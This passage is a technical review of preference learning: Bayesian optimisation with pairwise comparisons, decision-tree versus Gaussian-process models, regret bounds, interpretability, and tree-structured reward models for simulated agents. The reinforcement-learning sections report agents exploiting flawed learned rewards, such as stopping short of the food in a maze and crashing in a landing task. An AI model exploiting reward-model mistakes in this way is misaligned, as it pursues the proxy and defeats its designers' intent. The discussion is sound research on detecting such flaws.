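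Thompson sampling draws two utility functions from the posterior and compares the best option under one with the best under the other. The probability that a draw selects a given option is therefore the posterior probability that the option is best. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization with Preferential Feedback* that the algorithm can pick the two options separately, which takes less computation than searching over pairs.

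### Where a Gaussian process is uncertain

A Gaussian process stays uncertain about options far from any the person has compared, and the kernel determines what counts as far. The variance formula that Lazzaro and colleagues use depends only on the kernel and the pairs compared, not on the person's answers. Surprising answers can therefore correct the uncertainty only by changing the kernel's fitted lengthscale.

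A kernel that is too smooth therefore steers questions away from the places where the model is wrong. With a radial basis function kernel, a lengthscale of 300 and no answers yet, qEUBO is 0.35 for comparing flats at 900 and 1,200 and 0.03 for comparing flats at 990 and 1,010. Yet this tenant's utility drops by 1 between 990 and 1,010. The usual software also picks the single best-fitting lengthscale and treats it as known, so the stated uncertainty leaves out any doubt about the kernel.

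### What one tree leaves out

DT-PBO has the same kind of gap, but a wider one, because it treats its splits as certain. When two options fall in the same leaf, d and s are both zero, whether the tenant is known to be indifferent between them or has never been asked to compare them.

After four answers that all favoured the cheap side, the earlier tree that splits only on rent has leaves with estimated utilities of 0.834 and −0.834, in units of σ, and s is 1.01. The qEUBO is 0.854 for comparing a cheap flat with an expensive one and 0.834 for comparing two cheap flats. The algorithm would therefore choose a fifth comparison on rent, although the useful question is whether the tenant prefers A, which allows pets, to B, which does not.

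More answers about rent would narrow the gap between the two scores but never close it, because the expected maximum of two utilities exceeds the higher of their means whenever their difference is uncertain. Pairing the best leaf with any other leaf therefore always scores higher than pairing it with itself, so qEUBO by itself never selects two options from the same leaf. Answers about different leaves can still change the tree, because DT-PBO rebuilds it after every question and uses each comparison at every node that contains both options.

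This is why the sushi search needed its rule of giving priority to pairs within the best leaf. *DT-PBO* derives that rule from a broader score,

qEUBO(x, y) + w × I(x, y)

where w is a weight and I is the expected change in the leaf's consistency score once the person answers. For options in different leaves, I is zero. Suppose a leaf contains three comparisons, two favouring one side of its best split and one favouring the other, for a score of 1/3. A fourth comparison across that split would move the score to 1/2 or to 0 with equal probability, an average change of 0.25. With thirty comparisons and the same score, the average change would be only 0.03, so the bonus fades as evidence builds up.

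The rule used in the experiments corresponds to an infinite w, so its priority does not decrease. It also relies heavily on single answers. If a leaf contains no comparisons, one answer is enough to split it, because every attribute that separates the winner from the loser gets a perfect score of 1. If that answer is a mistake, the next questions concentrate on the wrong half of the leaf.

The sushi data could not show this weakness, because the simulated answers followed each person's ranking exactly. The tree and the Gaussian process both found the favourite for about 70% of people in fewer than nine questions, the number needed when always comparing the latest winner with a new sushi.

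Thompson sampling might make a special rule unnecessary. In the example with two leaves, the cheap leaf would have the higher value in both random draws about 90% of the time, and the algorithm would then compare two cheap flats.

### Uncertainty over the tree itself

A fuller remedy is to average qEUBO over many plausible trees, as Bayesian trees do with their predictions. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 to a further split on pets within the cheap leaf, and that if this split exists, the difference in utility between A and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The qEUBO of comparing A with B would rise from 0.834 to 0.834 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 1.03. This exceeds the 0.854 for another question about rent, so the algorithm would select the question about pets without any special rule.

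This requires a prior over trees and a way to sample from the posterior, since there are too many trees to list. *BARK* samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes random changes to the trees and accepts or rejects each one according to its posterior probability. Each sample defines a Gaussian process, which the method can use to compute an acquisition function.

BARK learns from numerical values, for which a Gaussian process has exact formulas. With comparisons, every proposed tree would need its own approximation, such as Laplace's. Each would be quick to compute for a tree with six leaves, but an algorithm might need thousands between questions. A designer could keep the model readable by showing the person a single tree and using the sampled trees only to choose questions. The person might then be confused by questions that are unrelated to the tree they see.

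### Regret bounds

Theorists usually study cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall of every option the person had to consider:

R(T) = Σₜ [u(x*) − (u(xₜ) + u(yₜ))/2]

Here x* is the best option, and xₜ and yₜ are the options in question t. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per question tends to zero. This measure matters more for a passenger who has to sit through both driving styles than for a tenant reading listings, who loses little by comparing two poor flats.

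Keeping cumulative regret low can conflict with making the best final recommendation. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared qEUBO with the algorithm it proposes on 30 simulated utilities. qEUBO had more than 2.5 times the cumulative regret but made slightly better final recommendations.

Xu and colleagues proved the first bound on cumulative regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation with continuous options. Their algorithm keeps every utility function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then compares the previous option with whichever option could beat it by the most under any of those functions. Lazzaro and colleagues proved a bound for Thompson sampling. The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) works in rounds, asking about the most uncertain pairs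 and then discarding options that are unlikely to be the best.

The table shows how fast each bound grows with the number of questions T, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| | Radial basis function | Matérn 5/2, two attributes | Matérn 5/2, five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | T^0.75 | not covered | not covered |
| Lazzaro and colleagues | T^0.5 | T^0.79 | T (no guarantee) |
| Kayal and colleagues | T^0.5 | T^0.64 | T^0.75 |

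Rougher kernels have weaker guarantees because they allow more kinds of utility function, and telling these apart takes more answers. With two attributes, Xu and colleagues' result for Matérn kernels holds only when the smoothness parameter is above 6, but the usual kernels have a value of 5/2 or less.

Xu and colleagues' bound was worse than those for numerical scores by a factor of about T^0.25, which they thought reasonable because a comparison contains less information than a score. Kayal and colleagues showed that the growth rate need not be any worse. The constant factors can still differ greatly. When Lazzaro and colleagues simulated a search among 63 catalysts, an algorithm that observed numerical yields had much lower regret than one that used comparisons after the same number of questions. Comparisons did better only if they were sufficiently cheap relative to measurements.

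All three bounds assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the kernel is known, and that the utility has a norm of at most B in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The norm is large when the utility varies in ways that the kernel makes improbable. For any two options,

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ B × (prior standard deviation of u(x) − u(y))

With a radial basis function kernel and a lengthscale of 300, a drop of 1 in utility between rents of 990 and 1,010 requires B to be at least 15. If the drop occurs between 999 and 1,001, B must be at least 150. A utility function with a true jump has no finite norm, so the bounds do not cover a tenant whose utility jumps.

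Large values of B also make the guarantees useless in practice. Lazzaro and colleagues' confidence interval for a difference in utility extends at least 4B standard deviations either way. With B = 15, the interval for flats at 900 and 1,200 is initially at least ±53, although the tenant's utilities for them differ by 1. Their theorem also requires Thompson sampling to draw from a posterior with standard deviations multiplied by the same factor, so it does not show that the posterior's own uncertainty is adequate.

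*DT-PBO* gives no regret bound, since its main theoretical result concerns only the accuracy of the split scores. Astudillo and colleagues prove that when qEUBO chooses n questions about a finite list of options, the expected regret of its recommendation falls faster than 1/n, but this guarantee does not apply to *DT-PBO*. One version of its conditions requires any two options to differ in utility by some minimum amount, and another requires a Gaussian process in which no option's utility is fully determined by the others. Two options in the same leaf violate both because the tree assigns them the same utility.

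If the correct splits were given, the kernel theory should apply, because a fixed tree is a Gaussian process with one unknown per leaf. For a tenant with a single cut-off worth 1 and a prior variance of 1, B would be only 0.71, however abrupt the drop. But there is no proof that the algorithm finds the correct splits, and a general proof is impossible for a greedy search that can miss preferences such as "furnished on a short lease or unfurnished on a long one".

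### Are the stated probabilities right?

A model is calibrated if the choices it predicts with 80% probability occur 80% of the time. *DT-PBO* reports accuracy and regret on human answers but not calibration. Accuracy can't replace it, because a model that is right 55% of the time could be well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on whether it gives probabilities of about 55% or 90%. The breast-cancer survey could be used to test calibration, because it has 856 held-out answers, two from each of 428 people. If 200 of the predictions were close to 80%, the observed frequency would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

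The tree is likely to be overconfident, because it uses the same answers to choose its splits and to estimate its leaves. Suppose a tenant compares flats with ten yes-or-no attributes and decides every comparison by tossing a coin. After thirty answers, any given split will separate the two flats in about 15 of the pairs. For the best of the ten splits, one side will typically have won about 11 of those 15 by chance. With DT-PBO's default settings, a tree that stops after that split gives the winning side a 72% chance of winning the next such comparison, when the true figure is 50%. Further splits would fit more of the noise.

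A Gaussian process also uses the same answers twice, first to fit the lengthscales and then to estimate the utilities. The risk of overfitting is probably small with one shared lengthscale, but a separate lengthscale for each of ten attributes gives the model many more ways to fit noise.

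## Whether a readable model helps people

If a decision tree and a Gaussian process predict about equally well, readability could be enough reason to choose the tree, provided that it helps people more than an explained Gaussian process would. There is a reasonable argument that it does, but hardly anyone has tested this on people.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A model can be simple enough to read directly, like a small tree, or a second method can describe it afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models because a description of a complicated model can't match it in every case. If it did, people could discard the model and use the description. If the two agree 90% of the time, the description is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

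A description can also match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may have made the same predictions without using race.

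*DT-PBO* adds that such errors are especially harmful in preference learning, because people use explanations to form their preferences as well as to check them. A tenant who is told that they like small flats may start choosing them, and the model will then learn from those choices. Some evidence suggests that people's stated preferences depend on what a system shows them. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011), users stated more preferences when the search tool displayed suggestions alongside its best matches. Among users who began without suggestions, 45% found the option they really wanted, and this rose to 80% when they switched to the version with suggestions.

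A decision tree describes its own predictions exactly, which protects people only from a wrong description of the model, because the predictions themselves may misrepresent the person's preferences. A tenant who believes a badly fitted tree is no better off than one who believes a bad description of a good model.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful attributes, simple and complex models often do about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. The tree and the Gaussian process had similar accuracy on sushi and breast-cancer screening, which fits this view.

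### What a Gaussian process can show

Rudin lists additivity among the constraints that can make a model readable, so the argument does not favour trees over every Gaussian process. *DT-PBO* makes the same exception, citing a 1999 paper by Tony Plate. An additive Gaussian process has one kernel per attribute:

k(x, y) = k₁(x₁, y₁) + k₂(x₂, y₂) + …

The utility is then a sum of one function per attribute, and the estimate for attribute i is

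gᵢ(x) = kᵢ(x)ᵀβ

where kᵢ(x) lists the covariances that come from attribute i alone. A tenant could look at a curve for rent and two bars for pets, each with a margin of error.

This is easier to read than a tree for some preferences but not others. If six yes-or-no attributes each contribute separately, six pairs of bars replace a tree with 64 leaves. But for the tenant who wants either a furnished flat on a short lease or an unfurnished one on a long lease, the two bars in each plot would be the same height. A tree with four leaves would show that preference exactly.

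The plots also need margins of error. Suppose the tenant's only answer is that they prefer A (900, pets) to D (1,200, no pets). The rent kernel has a lengthscale of 300, the two pet policies are treated as unrelated, and both prior variances and σ are 1. The fitted difference between the flats is then 0.90, with 0.65 from pets and the rest from rent. The tenant's answer doesn't show which attribute mattered, so this split comes entirely from the prior, which allows a larger difference between pet policies than between these two rents. The pets effect has a standard deviation of 1.1, so the tenant has little reason to take the estimate of 0.65 seriously.

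Shapley values can explain any model, additive or not. They divide the credit for a prediction among the attributes, using a formula from the theory of cooperative games:

cⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here cⱼ is the credit for attribute j, p is the number of attributes, and the sum runs over every set S of the other attributes. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the attributes in S are known. This amounts to revealing a flat's attributes one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction, and averaging over all possible orders.

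The result depends on how the method fills in the unknown attributes. Suppose a tenant's utility is 1 for a cheap flat and 0 for an expensive one, whatever its size. Half the flats are cheap, 80% of the cheap ones are small, and 80% of the expensive ones are large. The table shows why a small, cheap flat has a utility 0.5 above average.

| Unknown attributes filled in from | Credit to rent | Credit to size |
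|---|---|---|
| All flats | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flats that share the known attributes | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The second method gives size some of the credit, although the utility does not depend on size. Rudin finds the same mistake in the analysis of COMPAS. But other researchers object that the first method does not account for correlations and so produces unintelligible explanations when there are many attributes. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, report no consensus on which method to use, and use the second.

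Hu and colleagues also show that comparisons need their own version of the method. If the two flats' rents count as separate attributes, they can receive different credit just because of the order of the flats. The researchers' version reveals each attribute in both flats at once. For a model with utilities, this is equivalent to subtracting one flat's Shapley values from the other's. The tenant still gets an explanation of only one comparison at a time, whereas a tree or a set of additive curves covers every flat.

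### Two studies of explained choices

*DT-PBO* cites three studies as evidence that explanations help people find their preferred option sooner, but two of them offer little support for this. In *Comparative Explanations*, Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025) asked five people to make ten choices between pairs of artificial designs without explanations, and then ten with them. Each design had five inputs and four outputs, and the task was to maximise the sum of the first three outputs. The explanation was a table of reasons for and against each design, listing the inputs and outputs to which the predictions of two Gaussian processes were most sensitive near that design.

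The average utility was 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them, and the higher figure matched that of a simulated chooser who never made a mistake. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test treats the two sets of choices as coming from separate groups, when the same five people made both. If explanations had no effect, all five would still improve one time in 32. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because everyone had already done ten rounds before getting the explanations. The participants all worked in AI research, and the researchers told them what to maximise. Even a real effect would therefore reveal little about preferences, because nobody had to discover what they wanted.

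The second study, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024), considered how to adjust an exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back during lifting. The exosuit has two settings, one for help with lifting and one for help with lowering. The study used only simulated wearers, based on utilities that a Gaussian process had estimated from an earlier experiment in which 15 people compared pairs of settings while lifting a 2 kg load.

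They also used a second optimisation algorithm to simulate the person who supervises the search. It started with 90 data points, while the main algorithm started with three. The supervisor replaced a proposed setting with its own choice if the ratio between the Shapley values for lifting and lowering was very different from the one it was used to. This team did better than four alternatives for all 15 simulated wearers, and significantly better for ten. The alternatives included each algorithm alone and a supervisor that stepped in at fixed intervals. When the supervisor started with much less knowledge, every team did worse than the main algorithm alone. The study shows that Shapley values contain useful information for a well-informed simulated supervisor, but it doesn't show that people can use that information. Rodemann and colleagues call for a user study.

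Both studies explained Gaussian processes, so any support they give for explanation applies to the model that *DT-PBO* calls a black box. They don't show whether a tree would do better. The method of Rodemann and colleagues can also explain why the algorithm proposed a particular option, which a tree does not. When an acquisition function adds a term for estimated utility to a term for uncertainty, its Shapley values split into the same two parts. The user can then see whether the algorithm proposed a setting because its estimated utility is high or because that estimate is uncertain.

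### Sorting patients' messages

Leenders and colleagues chose a medical task to show where readability matters most. It comes from a benchmark that Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) built in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* for sorting patients' messages to their doctors by urgency. Clinicians differ about what counts as urgent, so the task is to decide which of two messages needs attention first. One part of the benchmark has two inboxes of 30 messages each, which experts wrote and paired with real, anonymised medical records. Clinicians compared all 435 pairs of messages in each inbox.

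A tree cannot split on raw text, so Leenders and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each message and record and fill in 11 attributes. They started with three attributes. To find more, their program collected comparisons that the tree got wrong or could not separate, and asked the language model to explain the clinicians' choices and propose a new attribute. The program dropped attributes that lowered accuracy on a validation set. A readable model showed where the data fell short, as in Rudin's experience with the electricity grid.

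| | First inbox (training) | Second inbox (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Tree using the language model's attributes | 84.0% | 69.9% |

*DT-PBO* reports that the best models from Gatto and colleagues reached about 72% without special training and 73% with it. Each test figure has a standard error of at least two percentage points, and probably more because the pairs are all drawn from the same 30 messages. The tree may therefore be slightly better than the language model alone and slightly worse than the best models, but neither difference is certain.

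The comparison with the language model is also uneven, because only the tree learned from the clinicians' answers in the first inbox. Training an additive model or a Gaussian process on the same 11 attributes would have shown whether the tree itself contributed anything, but the paper reports no such test.

Leenders and colleagues then removed each attribute in turn.

| Attribute removed | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
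|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 69.9% |
| How much action is needed now | 83.8% | 52.3% |
| Warning signs, such as chest pain | 83.9% | 58.6% |
| Diagnostic uncertainty | 83.9% | 64.3% |
| Action the patient asked for | 83.9% | 64.5% |

The most important attribute is the language model's rating of how much the clinician needs to do now, from 0 (nothing) to 4 (emergency). Removing it lowers performance by 17.6 points. The clinicians were answering nearly the same question. The instructions for proposing new attributes ruled out broad restatements of urgency or actionability, but this rating was one of the three starting attributes.

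A nurse can see from the tree that messages with a high rating come first, followed by those that mention breathing trouble or chest pain. The nurse can check for chest pain by reading the message, but the tree doesn't explain why the language model rated one message 3 and another 2. It shows how the judgements are combined, but not how the language model made the most difficult one. Reward models that apply a tree to a language model's ratings of text have the same problem.

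This is still better than a single unexplained ranking, because a nurse who disagrees with a rating can see and overrule it. A tree that used only checkable attributes would be better still, but without the rating the tree was right 52.3% of the time, about one standard error above a coin toss. If ties count as errors, that figure may somewhat understate the tree's accuracy. Leenders and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the extracted attributes and say medical experts should ideally choose them.

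### How a tree can mislead its reader

Small changes in the answers can change the tree's splits. In the earlier example, rent mattered more than pets to the tenant, but a tree learned from 30 random questions split on pets first about 18% of the time. If the tenant answered two separate sets of 30 questions, the two trees would have different first splits about 30% of the time, and a tenant who saw both might reasonably stop trusting either one.

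Splitting in either order gives the same four leaves, so the predictions may be no worse. Reading the leaves as a list of groups is therefore safer than treating the order of the splits as a ranking of importance.

When attributes are correlated, a tree can also split on the wrong one. Suppose a tenant cares only about rent, and a cheap flat has a utility 1 higher than an expensive one. Suppose also that 90% of cheap flats are small and 90% of expensive flats are large. After 30 random questions, size would have a higher consistency score than rent about one time in five. In those cases the tree would still predict fairly well, but it would wrongly show the tenant as preferring small flats. An additive Gaussian process would tend to divide the effect between rent and size, with wide margins of error on both, which is less tidy but closer to what the answers support.

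In the patient-message study, removing any single attribute changed the training accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so other combinations of attributes could explain the first inbox almost equally well. Some of those combinations failed badly on the second inbox. A clinician who saw only one tree would have no reason to suspect that very different trees fitted the same data. Refitting the tree to random resamples of the answers and reporting how often each attribute came first would reveal this without slowing the method much.

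Depth is the other limit. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. A full tree of depth three already has eight leaves. With a deeper tree, a person can still follow the path to a single flat's leaf, which has only six conditions even at depth six, but can no longer take in the whole preference. Leenders and colleagues pruned the patient-message tree for display and put the full version in an appendix, but they didn't report a separate accuracy for the pruned tree. The pruned tree is a simplified description of a larger model, so Rudin's objection to such descriptions applies to it too.

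### Reading and correcting a tree

No published study appears to have had people read or correct a tree of their own preferences. Allen, Moussa and Liu (2019) came closest to a working system in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*. A user chooses between pairs of cars, and the program learns a lexicographic preference tree, in which each node contains an attribute and a ranking of its values. The tree ranks two cars by the first node where they differ. The program displays the tree, and the user can correct it, for example by moving price above the number of seats or by ranking a medium price above a low one. The program then learns a new tree that must satisfy the corrections. Allen and colleagues planned a user study but did not report one.

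In their design, a correction always overrides the user's choices. This is sensible if the tree has confused rent with size, but people can also be wrong about their own preferences. A tenant may insist on a rent limit of 1,000 and then repeatedly choose flats at 1,050. A softer approach would turn each correction into a few artificial comparisons that later answers can outweigh, much as Theiner and colleagues did with data from other drivers.

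The designer can make some corrections to a Gaussian process too. If the tenant doesn't care about size, the designer can remove it from the kernel. A limit of 1,000 is harder to enter because the designer has to add a yes-or-no attribute for it, whereas in a tree the tenant only has to change the number at a split. A tree can also list the answers that support each split, so the designer of a reward tree can trace a reward back to particular preferences.

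In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), people answered questions about decision trees and two other readable formats, rule lists and decision sets. Participants were assumed to have some familiarity with decision trees and were told to rely only on the structure of each model. This tests whether people can follow a tree, but not whether they can tell that a tree misrepresents their preferences. A simple way to test that could be to show people a tree learned from their own comparisons and one learned from a stranger's, and ask which is theirs.

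People may also differ in which trees they find readable. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise comparisons to learn whether a user prefers shallower trees, fewer leaves or particular attributes, and then generates trees to match. The trees control simulated agents, and all the users were simulated too, so the results don't show what real readers want.

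Asking people to correct a model may reduce their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), a study with 153 participants, people who gave a system corrective feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate. The task involved images, where people can judge whether the system's answers are right, so the effect might differ when a model predicts their own taste. Lower trust would also be appropriate if a tenant had just found that the tree confused rent with size.

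## Learned rewards for agents and robots

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward model contains a mistake, training may push the agent to exploit it, whereas a tenant can turn down a poorly recommended flat. A readable reward model could let a designer find such mistakes before training starts. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tried decision trees and Gaussian processes as reward models on small simulated agents and simple robot tasks.

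### From whole flights to single steps

People judge agents by comparing trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did, such as two simulated flights of 20 seconds each. The agent needs a reward at every step. The usual assumption is that a person adds up the rewards of all the steps and compares the totals:

G(ξ) = R(x₁) + R(x₂) + … + R(x_T)

Here xₜ lists the attributes of step t in trajectory ξ, and G is the trajectory's return. Choices between trajectories follow the Bradley–Terry model, with returns in place of utilities. If a person prefers one flight to another, the preferred flight probably has the higher return, but the preference doesn't show which steps made the difference. Working this out is called credit assignment.

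Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, point out that people may not add up steps. They may give more weight to the end and to the most intense moments, or judge an agent by what it seemed about to do. Bewley and Lecue keep the sum because it is mathematically convenient and lets any standard algorithm train the agent.

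The zero point of utility, which is arbitrary when someone chooses between flats, can affect an agent's behaviour. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But if the agent can end an episode early, positive rewards encourage it to prolong the episode and negative rewards encourage it to finish. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) therefore made all rewards negative in a landing task, where finishing usually means success.

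### The four stages of a reward tree

A reward tree sorts steps into leaves by tests such as "altitude below 50" and gives every step in a leaf the same reward. In DT-PBO, each flat falls into one leaf, so the method can score a split by counting winners and losers on each side. A flight passes through several leaves, so Bewley and colleagues instead build the tree in four stages, refining Bewley and Lecue's earlier method.

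They first ignore the individual steps and estimate a return gᵢ for each trajectory by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. They then spread each return evenly over the trajectory's steps, and set a leaf's reward to the average over all the steps that fall into it:

rₗ = Σᵢ nᵢₗ (gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢₗ

where Tᵢ is the number of steps in trajectory i and nᵢₗ is the number of those steps in leaf l.

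The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf. The algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every attribute and threshold, and makes the split that results in the fewest wrongly predicted comparisons. It stops when no single split helps or the tree reaches a maximum size. Like DT-PBO, this search is greedy and can miss two splits that help only together. In the last stage, the algorithm removes splits one at a time until only the root is left, and keeps the version with the best balance between wrong predictions and number of leaves.

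Spreading each return evenly over a flight's steps is the crudest part of this method. Suppose that every step above a safe altitude has a true reward of 1 and every step below it has a true reward of 0. One flight spends all 20 steps high and has a return of 20. Another spends 10 steps high and 10 low and has a return of 10, so each of its steps gets 0.5. The low leaf then has a reward of 0.5, and the high leaf has a reward of (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/30 = 0.83. The high leaf still has the larger reward, but the difference between the two has shrunk from 1 to 0.33.

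Least squares, which solves for the leaf rewards that best reproduce the returns, would give exactly 1 and 0 here. Bewley and Lecue tried it and found it brittle. Suppose a third flight spends 19 steps high and one step in a third leaf, where the true reward is also 1, and the first stage estimates its return as 25 instead of 20. Least squares assigns the whole error to that one step and gives the third leaf a reward of 6, whereas even spreading gives it 1.25. They also tried TrueSkill, a rating system for video games, with leaves as the players and trajectories as the teams. It gave plausible rewards but would have taken seconds to evaluate each candidate split.

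### Three aircraft tasks

Bewley and colleagues tested reward trees on a simulated fast jet. In the Follow task, the agent turns to fly in formation with a second jet. In Chase, it pursues a randomly turning jet without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway. Each step has 30 attributes, such as distance, altitude and roll.

The researchers wrote a true reward for each task, and a program chose the flight with the higher return from each pair. Each run used 200 flights and 1,000 of these synthetic comparisons. After every flight, the program compared it with random earlier ones, and the algorithm regrew the tree, which the agent then used on the next flight.

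The table shows the share of performance lost when an agent uses the learned reward instead of the true one. This is how far the agent's true return fell below that of an agent using the true reward, divided by how far a random agent's return fell below the same level. The figures are medians over ten runs, with the best run in brackets. A negative figure means the agent did better with the learned reward, perhaps because that reward was easier to optimise.

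| | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the true reward | 3, all linear | 4, with one jump | 15, with four jumps |
| Neural network | 0.000 (−0.010) | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.014 (−0.030) |
| Tree that minimises wrong predictions | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.050 (0.011) |
| Tree that minimises variance, as in the first paper | 0.284 (0.158) | 0.126 (0.065) | 0.062 (0.010) |
| Gap between the network and the better tree | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.036 |

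The neural networks lost almost nothing, while the better trees, with only about 20 leaves, lost 4% to 12%. On Follow and Land, these trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did, but the agents trained on them flew worse. Accuracy on comparisons therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a reward will train an agent. Neither kind of model got much worse with only a quarter of the comparisons, or until about 20% of the answers were wrong.

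The gap narrows from Follow to Chase to Land, and Bewley and colleagues conjecture that trees catch up as the true reward becomes less linear. They say this needs further experiments, but a later version, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), states it as a finding in its conclusion.

Three tasks are too few to establish the trend, because their gaps would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The tasks also differ in their goals, the number of relevant attributes and the rules for ending an episode. Land may not even be the least linear task, since 11 of its 15 terms are linear and its largest jump is 10, compared with 100 in Chase. A better test would keep one task fixed and vary only how much of its reward comes from jumps.

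### Tracing a threshold to 49 comparisons

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves, and one of its splits captured the altitude limit of 50. Because each leaf's reward is an average over known steps, Bewley and colleagues could trace the penalty for low flying to the data that produced it. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight entered this leaf and the other entered the leaf on the other side of the split. The program always chose the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. A designer could watch these flights and decide whether the penalty is justified.

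The 49 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all the low flying occurs in the same four flights. If those flights shared some other fault, the same answers would support a threshold on that attribute instead. A designer can trace a reward to see where to look for this problem, but tracing doesn't rule it out.

Reading the tree also revealed mistakes. The ideal distance to the other jet was 20, but the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3. Another leaf had a high reward because of a single step in which the agent was far from its target. That step happened to come from the eighth-best flight and received an equal share of that flight's credit.

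### Feedback from 62 people

The aircraft experiments involved no human judges, but Bewley and Lecue had earlier collected comparisons from 62 people on four simpler tasks. For each task, every participant watched ten pairs of videos and rated their preference from 0 to 10, which gave 620 answers per task. The videos showed agents trained on the task's standard reward. Bewley and Lecue then trained new agents on the reward trees and scored them by the standard reward, which the participants had never seen.

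Agents learned to balance a pole and land a spacecraft almost as well as agents whose reward trees came from error-free synthetic answers. The rewards for the other two tasks were misaligned, meaning they encouraged behaviour people did not want. In a maze with food in one corner, the tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third, so the agent had no incentive to continue to the food. In the videos, most agents that reached the upper third had gone on to the food, so spreading credit evenly could not distinguish getting close to it from reaching it.

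The fourth task was to drive a car to a goal. When the car was far from the goal, the tree rewarded it for facing away. Successful cars had often turned away at first to get around an obstacle, whereas many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and got stuck. Bewley and Lecue could see the mistaken split in the tree and work out its cause. They suggest balancing the data better, or collecting comparisons while the agent trains so that people can penalise bad behaviour as it appears.

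### What an agent does with a stepwise reward

A tree's reward is constant within each leaf, so an agent gets no extra reward for improving within one. In the Chase tree, the distance splits gave no higher reward for moving from a distance of 43 to the ideal 20, although the true reward would rise by 23 per step. The aircraft agents planned ten steps ahead, so if every possible plan stayed in one leaf for those steps, all the plans would have the same predicted return and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

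The Chase tree also had a split that penalised moving away from the other jet, which was not part of the true reward. Bewley and colleagues see this as a sign of confusion about what caused the preferences, but suggest that the penalty may have helped guide the agent.

A designer can also add guidance without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, γ is the agent's discount factor and F is any function of the state. If F increases as the agent approaches a good leaf, the agent gets a signal at every step. But the added term cannot make one part of a leaf better than another, so it would not correct the missing threshold at 20.

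At a boundary, the problem is the reverse. The Chase agent learned to fly just above the altitude limit and broke it in 8 of 500 flights. The tree did not cause this, because the true reward has the same jump and no penalty for flying at 51. Suppose that at each step the agent gains 1 for every unit lower it flies and loses 100 if it is below the limit, and that its altitude varies around its target with a standard deviation of 5. The best target is then about 10 units above the limit. If better control reduces the standard deviation to 1, the best target is only about 3 units above it, so a more skilful agent flies closer to the limit. A pilot may want a larger margin, but comparisons can reveal this preference only if the flights leave different margins.

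A misplaced boundary does more damage. In the first paper's second experiment, one author gave all the feedback while the agents trained. In the maze, the leaf with the highest reward extended slightly beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped just short of it. In the landing task, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed.

Bewley and Lecue had stopped updating both trees after 100 episodes. When they spread the same number of comparisons over 300 episodes of the maze and 190 of the landing task, the best leaf in the maze tree shrank to fit the food, and the landing tree gained a penalty for descending too fast. Both agents then performed almost as well as agents trained on the standard reward.

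### Soft splits

One way to give a tree slopes is to make its splits gradual. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use trees in which each split sends a step to the left with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·x + b)))

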